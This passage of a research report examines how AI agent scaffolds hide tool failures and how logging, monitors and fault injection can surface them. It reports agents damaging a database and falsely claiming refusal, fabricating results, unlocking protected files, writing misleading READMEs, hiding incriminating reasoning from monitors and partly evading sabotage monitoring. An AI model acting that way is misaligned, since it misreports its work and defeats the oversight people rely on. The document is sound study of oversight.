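Anyone grading the agent by its declaration would have recorded 12 safe refusals, but Khurdi's database comparison revealed the damage. The task's built-in checks were also unreliable, because they tested only whether the agent had reopened an incident and whether the change was still at the right stage. Of the 58 damaging runs across all the models, 21 altered something else, and the checks passed all 21 as successes.

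The false refusals seem to be mainly a problem with Llama models. Khurdi had hoped to show that agents in general disguise damage as refusal, but the evidence didn't support this. Two other models damaged the database in 16 runs of the same task and falsely declared a refusal in only one. Claude Opus 4.6 did damage in five runs and never claimed to have refused. But an overseer who reads only final reports can't tell which kind of model they are dealing with.

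### Why failures go unseen in the trace

Reading traces takes a lot of time. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan et al., 2026) compared seven harnesses on 300 tasks, such as cleaning sales data and repairing software, using up to ten models. An average run added about 21,700 tokens of new text, including tool results and the model's reasoning, which is roughly 16,000 words, or about an hour's reading. An operator whose agents complete 100 such tasks a day would need about 13 people to read every trace in full.

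Most operators will search traces instead, which works only if they know what to search for and where. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes evaluators who had to do this. When a safeguard in Claude Fable 5 flagged a request, Claude Code could pass it to Claude Opus 4.8, and it recorded the switch in a separate log event, not in the answer. To find out which model had answered, evaluators had to search the logs and separate out those tasks. No tool had failed, and the record was complete, but a person reading only the answers would have credited some of them to the wrong model.

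Sometimes a failure is clearly recorded in the log, but nobody reads the entry. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes a component that looked for a configuration file in three places, all of them wrong. It then fell back to running without its usual filter and logged that it had done so. Nobody read the log line, and the component ran this way for five days. The tests passed throughout because the developers had set up the test files based on the same wrong assumption.

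It can also be hard to tell from a trace whether the model noticed a failure. The tool calls and results don't depend on the model's honesty, but its reasoning may be less informative. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and that it is better at controlling what it writes there.

### Twenty-two silent incidents in one agent system

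The missing configuration file is one of 22 incidents in Wu's study, the most detailed account of how long such failures last and who notices them. Wu runs a personal assistant on a single Mac. The assistant answers messages on WhatsApp and Discord, keeps a collection of notes, and runs about 40 scheduled jobs, such as writing an evening digest. It uses eight AI providers and has 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automatic checks.

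The incidents occurred between April 9 and June 2, 2026. Wu included a failure only if it reached the running system, continued for a time while every automatic indicator showed normal operation, and led to a full written investigation. The failures continued without any automatic warning for between 13 hours and 60 days.

| What went wrong | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody missed a step in running the system, or a diagnostic tool couldn't do its job | 8 | A new daily job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |
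| Software swallowed an error or removed its cause | 5 | An exhausted quota appeared as "HTTP 502" |
| The code relied on a false assumption | 4 | A component looked for its configuration file in the wrong places |
| The system turned an error or other misplaced text into a false statement | 4 | An encoding error became news of a "platform crisis" |
| The operating system or another platform behaved unexpectedly | 1 | An old version of the Bash shell disabled a monitoring program's own alarm |

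Only five of the 22 incidents are in the group for swallowed and diluted errors, so better error handlers alone would probably have left most of the failures silent. But the groups overlap, and the false statements often began with an error that the software had handled badly.

One swallowed error affected the checks themselves. Each check could pass, fail, or raise an exception, which gave it the status "error". The code that summarized the results worked roughly like this:

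```python
failed = [c for c in checks if c.status == "fail"]
if not failed:
    print("all invariants hold")
```

The system checked invariants, which are conditions that should always be true. Its code counted only failures, so checks that crashed were missing from the summary, and the system reported that everything was in order. In a later incident, the program that ran the checks looked for their code in the wrong field, so it ran empty code 67 times and recorded 67 passes. The problem went unnoticed for months, until Wu deliberately introduced a fault that a new check should have caught and the check still passed.

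The exhausted quota is a clear case of dilution. The assistant's main AI provider had failed repeatedly, so the system switched to a backup. Daytime jobs used up the backup's free quota, and the evening digest failed on two consecutive days. The provider's response explained the reason, but the explanation disappeared in three steps:

1. The adapter, which connects the system to its AI providers, wrapped the response in a general "502 Bad Gateway" error. The explanation was still in the body of that error.
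2. The proxy, which sits between the adapter and the jobs, used the error's short description and never read the body.
3. The job shortened what remained to the error code and its standard name.

The person who received the alert knew that the digest had failed, but "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" suggests a fault in a server or network. Someone who believed that might restart the server or wait for it to recover, but the useful remedies were to buy more quota or move the daytime jobs to another provider.

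The "platform crisis" began with one malformed character in a saved note. A nightly job uses a language model to extract interesting points from about 290 notes and then connect them. The character cut off one of the job's requests to the model, and the adapter rejected it with an error. A logging function wrote the error to the output stream the job used for its data, so the job saved "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" as though it were a point from the notes. In the next step, the model looked for a theme in the saved points and wrote a confident analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

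Wu calls this pattern "fail-plausible" because the system converts an internal error into a believable false report. The model had received the error text where its instructions led it to expect notes. This resembles the experiments in which models repeated "[REDACTED]" or made up a replacement for it. The most important repair was a single change to the script that sent log messages to a separate stream.

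An ordinary script can also produce this kind of falsehood. When the model failed during a weekly review, a script filled the report with leftover headings and recorded that the model had written the review. The result looked normal enough to pass casual inspection for weeks.

The 60-day silence concerned backups to an external disk. The operating system was denying access requests from scheduled jobs and from the tools Wu was using to investigate. Those tools returned empty output, which the investigators recorded as normal. The output was misleading in the same way as the empty list in the orders example. Wu tested and rejected six explanations before finding the denied requests in the operating system's log.

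### Who noticed, and what they could notice

According to Wu, a person reading the assistant's output caught roughly 70 percent of the silent failures. The first clue was often a vague complaint, for example that a digest looked shallow or that yesterday's analysis hadn't arrived. Wu now spends half an hour a week using the assistant as an ordinary user would, without programming, and reports that this still finds more than the automatic checks.

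Wu also asked whether the automatic checks could have caught the first 15 incidents in advance. They would have fully prevented none and given partial warning of two. After Wu added new ones, the checks would have at least partly blocked 13 of the 15 from recurring. In 12 of the incidents, nobody had thought to check the relevant part of the system.

These figures come from one system with an unusually attentive operator. Wu classified the incidents with Claude, which also helped build the system and write the paper, and no independent reviewer checked their decisions. Wu presents the 70 percent share as approximate and doesn't expect it to hold elsewhere.

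Wu's selection of incidents also favors human readers. A fault that an automatic test caught before release never became a silent incident, so the study can't compare how many failures people and tests find overall. The study also leaves out every failure that nobody had noticed by the time it ended.

People are much more likely to notice a missing message, a garbled title or a digest about an implausible crisis than a wrong total that looks ordinary, such as 21,500. The incidents that people caught are therefore probably easier to spot than the ones they missed, and reading the output is a poor way to catch a plausible default value that was substituted without reporting the error.

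### When alerts fail

An alert could notify the operator about the west server without relying on the model to report the problem or on a person to go looking for it. But alerts are also software and can fail. During one outage of the program that delivers messages in Wu's system, three separate alarms failed. A filter for quiet hours blocked both alert channels, including the one for emergencies. Another program detected the problem but only logged a warning, and a restart script reported success without checking that the restart had worked.

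An alert can become a source of false information. Wu's system once saved an alert in the chat history as though the assistant had written it. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied with instructions to change the computer's security settings. The system now removes alerts from the conversation before sending it to the model.

### Would reporting every error bury the serious ones?

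Most tool errors in an agent's work don't matter much. Yao and colleagues labeled the errors in a sample of 6,864 runs from Harness-Bench. In the general part of the sample, the agent recovered after 89.8 percent of the labeled tool errors. Of 1,400 runs that earned full credit by delivering everything the task required, 403 (29 percent) contained an error, though this count includes mistakes other than tool errors.

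If the operator received an alert for each of these errors, many alerts would be about work that was already finished and correct. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 runs a day produce 300 tool errors. At the recovery rate in Harness-Bench, the agents would recover from about 269 of them. An operator who found that 18 of the first 20 alerts needed no action might reasonably stop checking.

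Hospitals have long dealt with this problem, which they call alarm fatigue. Drew and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded more than 2.5 million alarms in five intensive care units over 31 days, including 187 audible alarms per bed per day. They examined 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 89 percent of them false. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96 percent of drug safety alerts in computerized prescribing systems.

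Overriding an alert can be the right decision, so these percentages don't measure how many real dangers clinicians missed. Hospital alarms also need immediate attention, while an operator could read a list of tool errors at the end of the day. But the basic objection still applies to agents, because people who receive mostly unimportant warnings have good reason to pay less attention to the next one.

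This supports sorting errors rather than hiding them. In the invented example, an operator who received alerts only for errors without a recovery would get about 31 a day instead of 300. The scaffold could still record and count the rest.

Counting is especially useful for repeated errors, as an example from Harness-Bench shows. Across 261 runs with a Qwen model, the harness Goose received 69 calls to tools that it didn't have. Of these, 68 were for a tool named `read` or `read_file`. Another harness, OpenCode, has a file-reading tool with one of those names and received no calls to missing tools. Sixty-nine alerts would have been a nuisance, but the developer could have learned which tool to add from one line in a weekly summary.

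Costly failures may also deserve attention even if the agent eventually recovers. In one run, the harness Nanobot removed recent tool results to save space, and the agent repeatedly read small parts of the same source files. The agent didn't start writing its solution until its 46th request to the model. The operator pays for repeated reads even when they succeed, so an alert based only on error messages could miss the problem, but a limit on requests or spending would catch it.

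Failures that change the answer are harder to identify. A successful call after an error doesn't prove that the agent completed the work. In a task about recovering certificates, the Qwen model in Goose eventually read the files and queried the database, but it never wrote a plan and didn't produce six required outputs. An alert that cleared as soon as a later call succeeded would have hidden this. In the orders example, the operator needs to know whether any later call returned the west region's figures and whether the total includes them.

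OpenAI already sorts warnings by severity when it monitors its agents for misaligned behavior, meaning actions that go against what users or the company intended. In a simulation of 50,319 coding tasks, its monitor raised 42 flags of severity 3 or higher for GPT-6 Sol, and less severe flags on 14.8 percent of the tasks, or about 7,400. A security team could carefully investigate 42 cases, but not 7,400. OpenAI's live monitoring system pages the security team only for warnings of the highest priority.

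These flags concern misconduct, not broken tools, but they show that a large operator can separate a few serious cases from thousands of minor ones. The sorting is imperfect, as GPT-6 Sol had some success at avoiding the highest priority when OpenAI tested it on sabotage tasks. Failed tool calls don't involve deliberate evasion, but if an error handler silently returns a default value, the monitor has no error to sort.

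### Legal duties on logs and human oversight

The European Union's AI Act requires operators of high-risk AI systems to keep records and assign people to oversee those systems. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. The rules would not normally cover an agent that only adds up a company's orders.

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people monitor how the system operates and identify situations where it may present a risk. Companies that provide or use such systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period.

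Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to detect and deal with anomalies and malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires organizations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

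The Act doesn't specifically require developers to log every failed tool call or report it to a person. Still, a provider would have trouble arguing that overseers can detect malfunctions if its scaffold replaces errors with ordinary-looking data before writing the log.

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The new dates are December 2, 2027, for systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and August 2, 2028, for AI that serves as a safety component in products such as elevators.

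## Which changes keep recovery and make failures visible?

A scaffold can let the model recover from the west server's timeout and still inform people of it by sending the error both to the model and to a record the model can't change.

### The orders example, repaired

```python
import json

orders = {"north": 12_000, "south": 9_500, "west": 6_000}
missing = {}

def fetch_orders(region):                          # the tool, unchanged
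    if region == "west":
        raise TimeoutError("no reply from the west server")
    return [orders[region]]

def record(region, error):
    entry = {"tool": "fetch_orders", "region": region,
             "type": type(error).__name__, "message": str(error)}
    with open("failures.jsonl", "a") as log:
        log.write(json.dumps(entry) + "\n")

def run_tool(region):                              # the scaffold
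    try:
        rows = fetch_orders(region)
    except Exception as error:
        record(region, error)
        if not isinstance(error, TimeoutError):
            raise
        missing[region] = str(error)
        return {"is_error": True, "content": f"TimeoutError: {error}"}
    missing.pop(region, None)
    return {"is_error": False, "content": rows}

results = [run_tool(region) for region in orders]  # the model's part
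total = sum(sum(r["content"]) for r in results if not r["is_error"])

print(f"Total: {total}")                           # the final report
for region, cause in missing.items():
    print(f"Not included: {region} ({cause})")
```

The first line loads Python's `json` library, which turns data into text. The figures in `orders` and the tool are the same as before. `missing` starts empty, and the scaffold will use it to store the name of each region it has no figures for and the reason.

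The function `record` writes one failure to a file. It puts the tool's name, the region, and the exception's type and message into `entry`. It opens the file in append mode (`"a"`), so a new failure never overwrites an old one, and `log.write` adds the entry as a single line.

`run_tool` still tries the call and catches `Exception`, but the handler now calls `record` first, so every failure goes into the file. The `isinstance` line then checks whether the exception is a timeout, the only error this scaffold's author expects. If it is anything else, `raise` passes it on and the run stops. A misspelled `orders` would stop the program at the first region instead of producing a total of zero.

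After a timeout, the handler adds the region to `missing` and returns a result marked as an error, with the exception's type and message. The model can then try again or carry on without the region. The last two lines of the function run only if the call worked. `missing.pop` removes the region if an earlier failed attempt had added it (the `None` prevents an error if it was never added), and the `return` line passes on the figures as a normal result.

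The lines that compute `results` and `total` stand in for the model, which requests each region and adds up only the results that aren't errors. The scaffold then prints the report and adds a line for each region still in `missing`:

```
Total: 21500
Not included: west (no reply from the west server)
```

Because the scaffold writes the second line, the user sees it even if the model forgets to mention the timeout.

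The handler is as broad as the one it replaces. *Exceptions*, part of OpenTelemetry's open standard for recording what programs do, includes a Java template with a similar structure. The template catches `Throwable`, records the exception and its type, marks the operation as failed and rethrows the exception.

A real scaffold would need more than this. An agent with access to a command line could edit `failures.jsonl`, so the file belongs somewhere the agent's tools can't reach. The list of expected errors would also need to be longer. If the model misspelled a region as "wset", Python would raise a `KeyError` and the run would stop, although the model could easily have corrected the name. The repair works only if the tool raises an exception. If `fetch_orders` caught the timeout itself and returned an empty list, the new scaffold would report 21,500 with no warning.

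### Five changes tested on agents

Researchers have tested several other changes on agents, some aimed at failures that raise no exception. The table groups the results by what each change added.

| What the researchers added | Tested by | Result across the faults tested | Result for quiet failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt against inventing values | Kaynar and colleagues | Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% | With partial data, it went from 38% to 40% |
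| A prompt to check every result | Kraishan | No measurable change in noticing | Noticing went from 60.6% to 59.6% |
| A monitor that checks the agent's work | Kaynar and colleagues | Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8% | With partial data, it fell from 38.3% to 32.1% |
| A warning attached to suspect results | Panthi and Abdelfattah | Tested only on quiet failures | Completed tasks rose from 10.9% to 28.1% |
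| A note that repeats the error as a user message | Woo and colleagues | On ToolMaze, success after explicit errors rose by 14.2 points for smaller models and 10.5 for larger ones | Does nothing without an error to detect |

The easiest of these changes is to the prompt. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* tested a prompt that instructed agents to report unavailable data and never to state a value they had not obtained from a tool. The prompt cut fabrication after permission errors from 15 to 6 percent and hardly affected the share of correct answers. It didn't help with partial data because an agent that treats partial data as complete doesn't detect that it is breaking the instruction.

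Kraishan tried to help agents notice failures by telling two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check briefly after each call whether the result was what they expected. This made no measurable difference. A short warning had helped the models in *Tools Fail*, but those models were asked to judge one result at a time, while Kraishan's agents had to spot the problem in the middle of a longer task. Kraishan tried only one wording on one model family, so the experiment can't rule out that a better prompt would work.

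### A monitor that checks the answer

The monitor in Kaynar and colleagues' experiment is a second, stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, combined with ordinary code. Once an error has appeared in the trace, the monitor reviews each of the agent's steps. It can send the agent advice up to five times per run, for example to stop repeating a call that can't succeed. When the agent submits an answer, the monitor applies up to four checks:

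1. If the task asks for a sum, average or count, code recalculates it from the rows the agent retrieved and rejects an answer that doesn't match.
2. For other values, code searches the tool results and rejects the answer if none of its main values appears there.
3. If the answer contains no value that code can check, the monitor asks the agent to restate its result.
4. A model checks whether the agent has answered a different question from the one in the task.

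A rejection comes with advice, and the agent may revise its answer once. A mistaken rejection therefore doesn't have to cost a correct answer.

The monitor raised the share of correct answers from 45.6 to 56.3 percent. The weakest agents gained most, with the smallest Llama model rising from 19 to 39 percent. Some of that improvement may come from the advice of a much better model. With the monitor, Claude Haiku 4.5, which was already good at recovering, gave 5.7 percentage points fewer correct answers and 6.9 points fewer fabrications. An operator would accept that tradeoff only if a wrong answer did more damage than a missing one.

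These checks don't catch partial data. Suppose a tool should return a file with three rows, for north, south and west, but returns only the first two. The agent reports a total of 21,500. The monitor's code adds 12,000 and 9,500, also gets 21,500, and accepts the answer. The answer follows from the data the agent received, and nothing in that data indicates that a row is missing.

The monitor also starts only after a visible error, and a shortened file doesn't produce one. It never acted in 224 of the 324 runs assigned to partial data. Running the checks every time would fix that problem but not the arithmetic one, for which the code would need an independent figure to compare with, such as the number of rows the file should have.

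### Receipts for suspect results

Panthi and Abdelfattah base such a comparison on the tools' past behavior. Their program looks for rules that held in every result from runs without faults. Such a rule might be that a price is positive, that an order's status is one of a few words, or that a result repeats the customer number from the request. The program then checks each new result against these rules. If a result breaks a rule, the program leaves the result unchanged and attaches a receipt that names the broken rule and lists other tools the agent could try. The agent can ignore the receipt.

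These rules would catch some versions of the missing region but not others. If a tool normally returned each region's total as a positive number and a faulty handler returned 0 for west, the program would flag the zero. If a single tool added up all the regions and returned 21,500, the program would not flag it, because the number is positive.

The receipts helped all four models in the main ToolMaze experiment and a fifth in a separate one. Agents completed 90 of 320 tasks with receipts and 35 without, so they still failed most tasks even with receipts. In simulated customer service for a shop, one model completed 55 of 100 tasks with receipts and 41 without them. All of that gain came from tasks where a fault gave an order an impossible status. When the payment didn't match the price of the items, the model completed 35 of 50 tasks with or without receipts.

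The most useful part of the receipt was the list of other tools. Without it, the warning did no better than no warning, and restoring it raised completion by 11.4 points. Details about the broken rule made no detectable difference, though the test could easily have missed an effect of about 10 points. This suggests that an error message for a model should list what the model can do next. A person investigating the fault still needs the details about the broken rule.

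The researchers tested the program on eight kinds of faults it wasn't designed for, derived from Wu's list of silent incidents. It detected about 46 percent of the faults. In one model's runs, it caught 25 of 30 faults that affected structured values such as numbers, but only 6 of 27 in ordinary text. The receipts didn't raise the completion rate in this test, where about two thirds of the tasks succeeded anyway.

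False alarms can do harm too. In 114 pairs of runs without any fault, the program issued 16 unnecessary receipts. Five tasks succeeded only with receipts enabled and five only without them, so the average effect was zero. Receipts added about 7 percent to the cost of a run, while a second model that reviewed each call before it ran added almost 500 percent and helped less.

### Telling the model about an error in a different place

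Woo and colleagues varied where the model received an error report while keeping its content the same. Normally, the error appears only in the tool's result. In the version they eventually chose, the inference engine also adds a user message after the failed call that lists the tool, its arguments and the error, followed by a sentence of advice. For a temporary fault, the advice is "This is a temporary failure. Retrying the same call is expected to succeed."

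The note's placement had a large effect on Llama 3.1 8B. An earlier version removed the failed call from the conversation and put the note in the user's original request. With that version, the model kept calling tools after errors that no retry could fix, and adding "Do not call any tool again" didn't stop it in any of 60 cases. Putting the note in a new user message after the failed call stopped it in 59 of 60. The change made much less difference for most other models, and one did slightly worse with the new message.

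The 14.2-point and 10.5-point gains on ToolMaze came mostly from temporary faults. The same method had no measurable effect on the explicit errors in Kraishan's tasks, where success changed by −1.1 points for smaller models and +0.5 for larger ones. Correcting one step may not be enough to change how a long task ends.

The results for refused access matter more to an overseer. A coding agent had to fetch data from a service that denied it permission. With the note, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs and never wrote a results file. Without the note, the agent using the smaller Qwen3 model reported the problem in 67 percent of runs and wrote a file of invented results in 33 percent. With the larger model, both figures were 50 percent. These percentages are rough because each model had only six tasks.

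The engine has to infer the kind of error from the text. It gave the right advice for only 29.8 percent of ToolMaze's explicit errors, the wrong advice for 3.9 percent and none for the rest. A scaffold that was given the exact fault did better by another 17 to 19 points, even though it left its advice inside the tool result. The engine's rules classify "TimeoutError: no reply from the west server" as temporary, but they classify LangChain's JavaScript version, which begins with just "Error:", as ambiguous, so the model would get no advice.

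Two side effects need attention. Advice to retry could lead an agent to make the same payment twice. Text from a tool also now arrives in a user message, which models tend to treat as more authoritative than tool output, so an attacker could hide instructions in an error.

This method also creates a gap in the records. The engine adds the note only to the copy of the conversation that the model reads, so the scaffold's history doesn't contain it. A trace made from that history shows an agent that changed course for no visible reason. The engine does write each detected error to its log and list it in a header on the response, but an operator who wants to know what the model read has to save that information with the trace. Receipts avoid this problem because they are part of the tool result.

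### Typed errors that keep their cause

The engine had to guess because most tool errors arrive as plain text. A typed error instead gives each important fact its own field. The orders tool could raise one like this:

```python
class RegionUnavailable(Exception):
    def __init__(self, region, retry_safe):
        super().__init__(f"no orders received from {region}")
        self.region = region
        self.retry_safe = retry_safe

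def fetch_region(region):
    try:
        return fetch_orders(region)
    except TimeoutError as error:
        raise RegionUnavailable(region, retry_safe=True) from error
```

The scaffold can now read the region and whether a retry is safe from fields, without interpreting a sentence. None of the 21 failures in Mehan's audit of MCP servers included whether a retry was safe. `from error` keeps the original timeout in the traceback. The scaffold also has to copy the fields and the cause into the result it sends to the model, because the model never receives the Python object.

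Some evidence suggests that agents benefit from better-structured errors. Woo and colleagues cite an experiment in which feedback that named the permitted alternatives raised one model's successful repairs from 14 to 36 of 50 tasks. They also cite a study of database queries in which raw error messages worked about as well as more elaborate feedback. Structure probably helps most when the raw message doesn't already make clear what to do.

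### Failure rates and retry counts

Programs can use OpenTelemetry to send out data that lets people monitor them as they run. It records each operation as a span, which has a start, an end and a set of labeled facts. An April 2026 version of its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which the project labels as still in development, defines a span for tool calls. This span includes the tool's name and, if the call ended in an error, an `error.type` such as "timeout".

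By default, the span leaves out the call's arguments and result because they may contain private information. If an error handler had replaced the west server's timeout with an empty list, the default span would contain neither the error nor the list.

Where the developer starts and ends the span also matters. A span around `run_tool` in the original program would show three successful calls, because the handler catches the timeout before the span ends. A span around `fetch_orders` would show two successes and a timeout. The developer has to measure the call inside the handler, before the error is caught.

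Retries can also hide failures. According to OpenTelemetry's *Recording errors*, a span must not have an error status if the operation ended without an error. If one span covers three attempts and only the third succeeds, the span's status doesn't show the two failures. The attributes listed for tool calls don't include a retry count, so a developer has to add one or give each attempt its own span.

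The same guidance recommends including `error.type` in measurements of how long operations take. An operator can then count errors by type and, if the measurements also include the tool's name, calculate a failure rate for each tool. This works only if the software fills in the field. For MCP tools, the convention is to set it to `tool_error` when a result has the `isError` flag. In a GitHub issue, the developer strawgate reported that FastMCP, a library for building MCP servers, wasn't setting `error.type` at all. A chart based on that field would have shown no errors, however often the tools failed.

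AWS, Amazon's cloud division, recommends acting on these rates automatically. Its *AGENTOPS04-BP03 Develop fallback behavior and error handling for tool invocations* describes a cutoff that blocks a tool when, for example, half its calls within 60 seconds fail or five in a row time out. The system tries the tool again after perhaps 30 seconds. The cutoff prevents hundreds of agents from repeatedly calling a server that is down.

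AWS also recommends fallback chains, in which an agent moves from the main tool to a second one, then to a reduced service and finally to a person. A fallback can be as misleading as a silent default if nobody knows the agent used the fallback. If the orders agent took the west region's figures from last week's backup, it should state that in the final report.

AWS gives no test results for these engineering recommendations. Recording failures presumably helps an operator who looks at the records. But a failure rate counts only errors, so a tool that returns wrong data without raising an error will have a low failure rate. Kraishan recommends also checking the content of results when they enter the conversation.

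### Static checks and deliberate faults

A static check for broad handlers would flag the repaired `run_tool` as well as the original. A narrower rule could require every handler in the scaffold to either re-raise the exception or call `record`. Aspirator found real bugs in ordinary software with rules of this kind. None of the agent experiments above tested such rules, and the rules can't find an error that disappears in a line with no handler, as in Khurdi's benchmark.

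Fault injection tests what the program does, whatever its code looks like. Three faults are enough to show what the repair fixed and what it left alone:

| Fault in `fetch_orders` | Original program | Repaired program |
|---|---|---|
| The west server times out | Prints 21500 | Prints 21500 and names west |
| A programmer misspells `orders` | Prints 0 | Records the error and stops |
| The tool returns an empty list for west | Prints 21500 | Prints 21500 |

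The third fault shows that the developer still needs a check on the tool's output, such as a rule that an empty region requires confirmation.

Kraishan and Kaynar et al. have both released their fault-injection software, so a developer doesn't have to build everything from scratch. Kraishan's includes a test that confirms the injector produces each fault exactly once and adds none to runs without a planned fault. The developer also needs to check that the agent encountered the fault. When Kraishan removed a tool, the agent tried to use it in only 71 percent of trials, so counting the other trials as successful recoveries would overstate the recovery rate.

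Researchers have used fault injection to measure agents' failures, so it is practical. Their experiments didn't address whether teams that use it end up with fewer hidden failures.

### Sorting errors and escalating them

The repaired example sorts errors into two groups, timeouts and everything else. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SHIELDA*, propose a much finer system. From 55 earlier studies, they compiled a list of 36 kinds of exception that can occur in an agent's work, including unavailable tools, outdated memories and badly structured plans. A classifier identifies the kind, and the system looks up one of 48 handling patterns. Each pattern combines three choices:

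- what to do about the failed step, such as retrying it or asking a person
- whether to continue, skip the step or abandon the current attempt
- how to repair the agent's state, for example by undoing earlier changes

When a tool call fails, the system retries it with increasing delays. If the retries fail, it can pass the problem to a person, another agent or a backup program, and it logs every decision.

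The evidence for this design is limited, since Zhou and colleagues tested it on only one case. They used AutoPR, an agent that prepares code changes on GitHub, and asked it to add a reviewer and state in the project's README file that it had requested a review. AutoPR tried to do this by editing a protected file, and GitHub rejected the edit. Retrying would have failed, so the next step was to trace the file's name back to the agent's plan and give the agent a new prompt forbidding changes to such files. The agent then produced a second plan, which worked.

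The researchers had written the request to provoke this failure, and they did the logging component's work by hand. Their definition of success is also debatable. The reviewer's account name was made up. In its second attempt, the agent created a text file addressed to that account and wrote in the README that it had requested a review. GitHub raised no more errors, but a person reading the README would have believed that a review was coming.

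### What stopping too often costs

A scaffold that stops for every error will often fail to finish long tasks. If each call has an independent 1 percent chance of failing, an agent that stops at the first failure will finish about 67 percent of runs with 40 calls (0.99⁴⁰) and 37 percent of runs with 100 calls. Someone has to restart the rest. AWS advises against designs in which a scaffold can only return an error or halt when a tool fails.

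A monitor can also stop correct work. An early version of Kaynar and colleagues' monitor only asked a model whether the agent had made up its answer. Of its 118 rejections, 39 were of correct answers and 46 were of wrong ones. The researchers then moved most of the checking into code and let the agent respond to a rejection, which made mistakes less harmful.

A developer can limit these drawbacks by stopping runs only for errors that nobody has classified yet. The developer can then check the log for errors the model could have handled and add them to the expected list. A "wset" error, for example, would stop only one run.

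Permission errors need separate treatment, because a model may be able to get past them when it shouldn't. Kaynar and colleagues normally prevented agents from changing file permissions. When they allowed it, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers on tasks with locked files rose from 9.7 to 81.9 percent, by far the largest improvement in their study. The lock was only an obstacle in the test, but in a company somebody may have locked the file on purpose. An agent that unlocks it will report a correct total with no sign that anything was wrong. A scaffold can show the model the permission error so that it can look for another source, but a person should decide whether to unlock the file.
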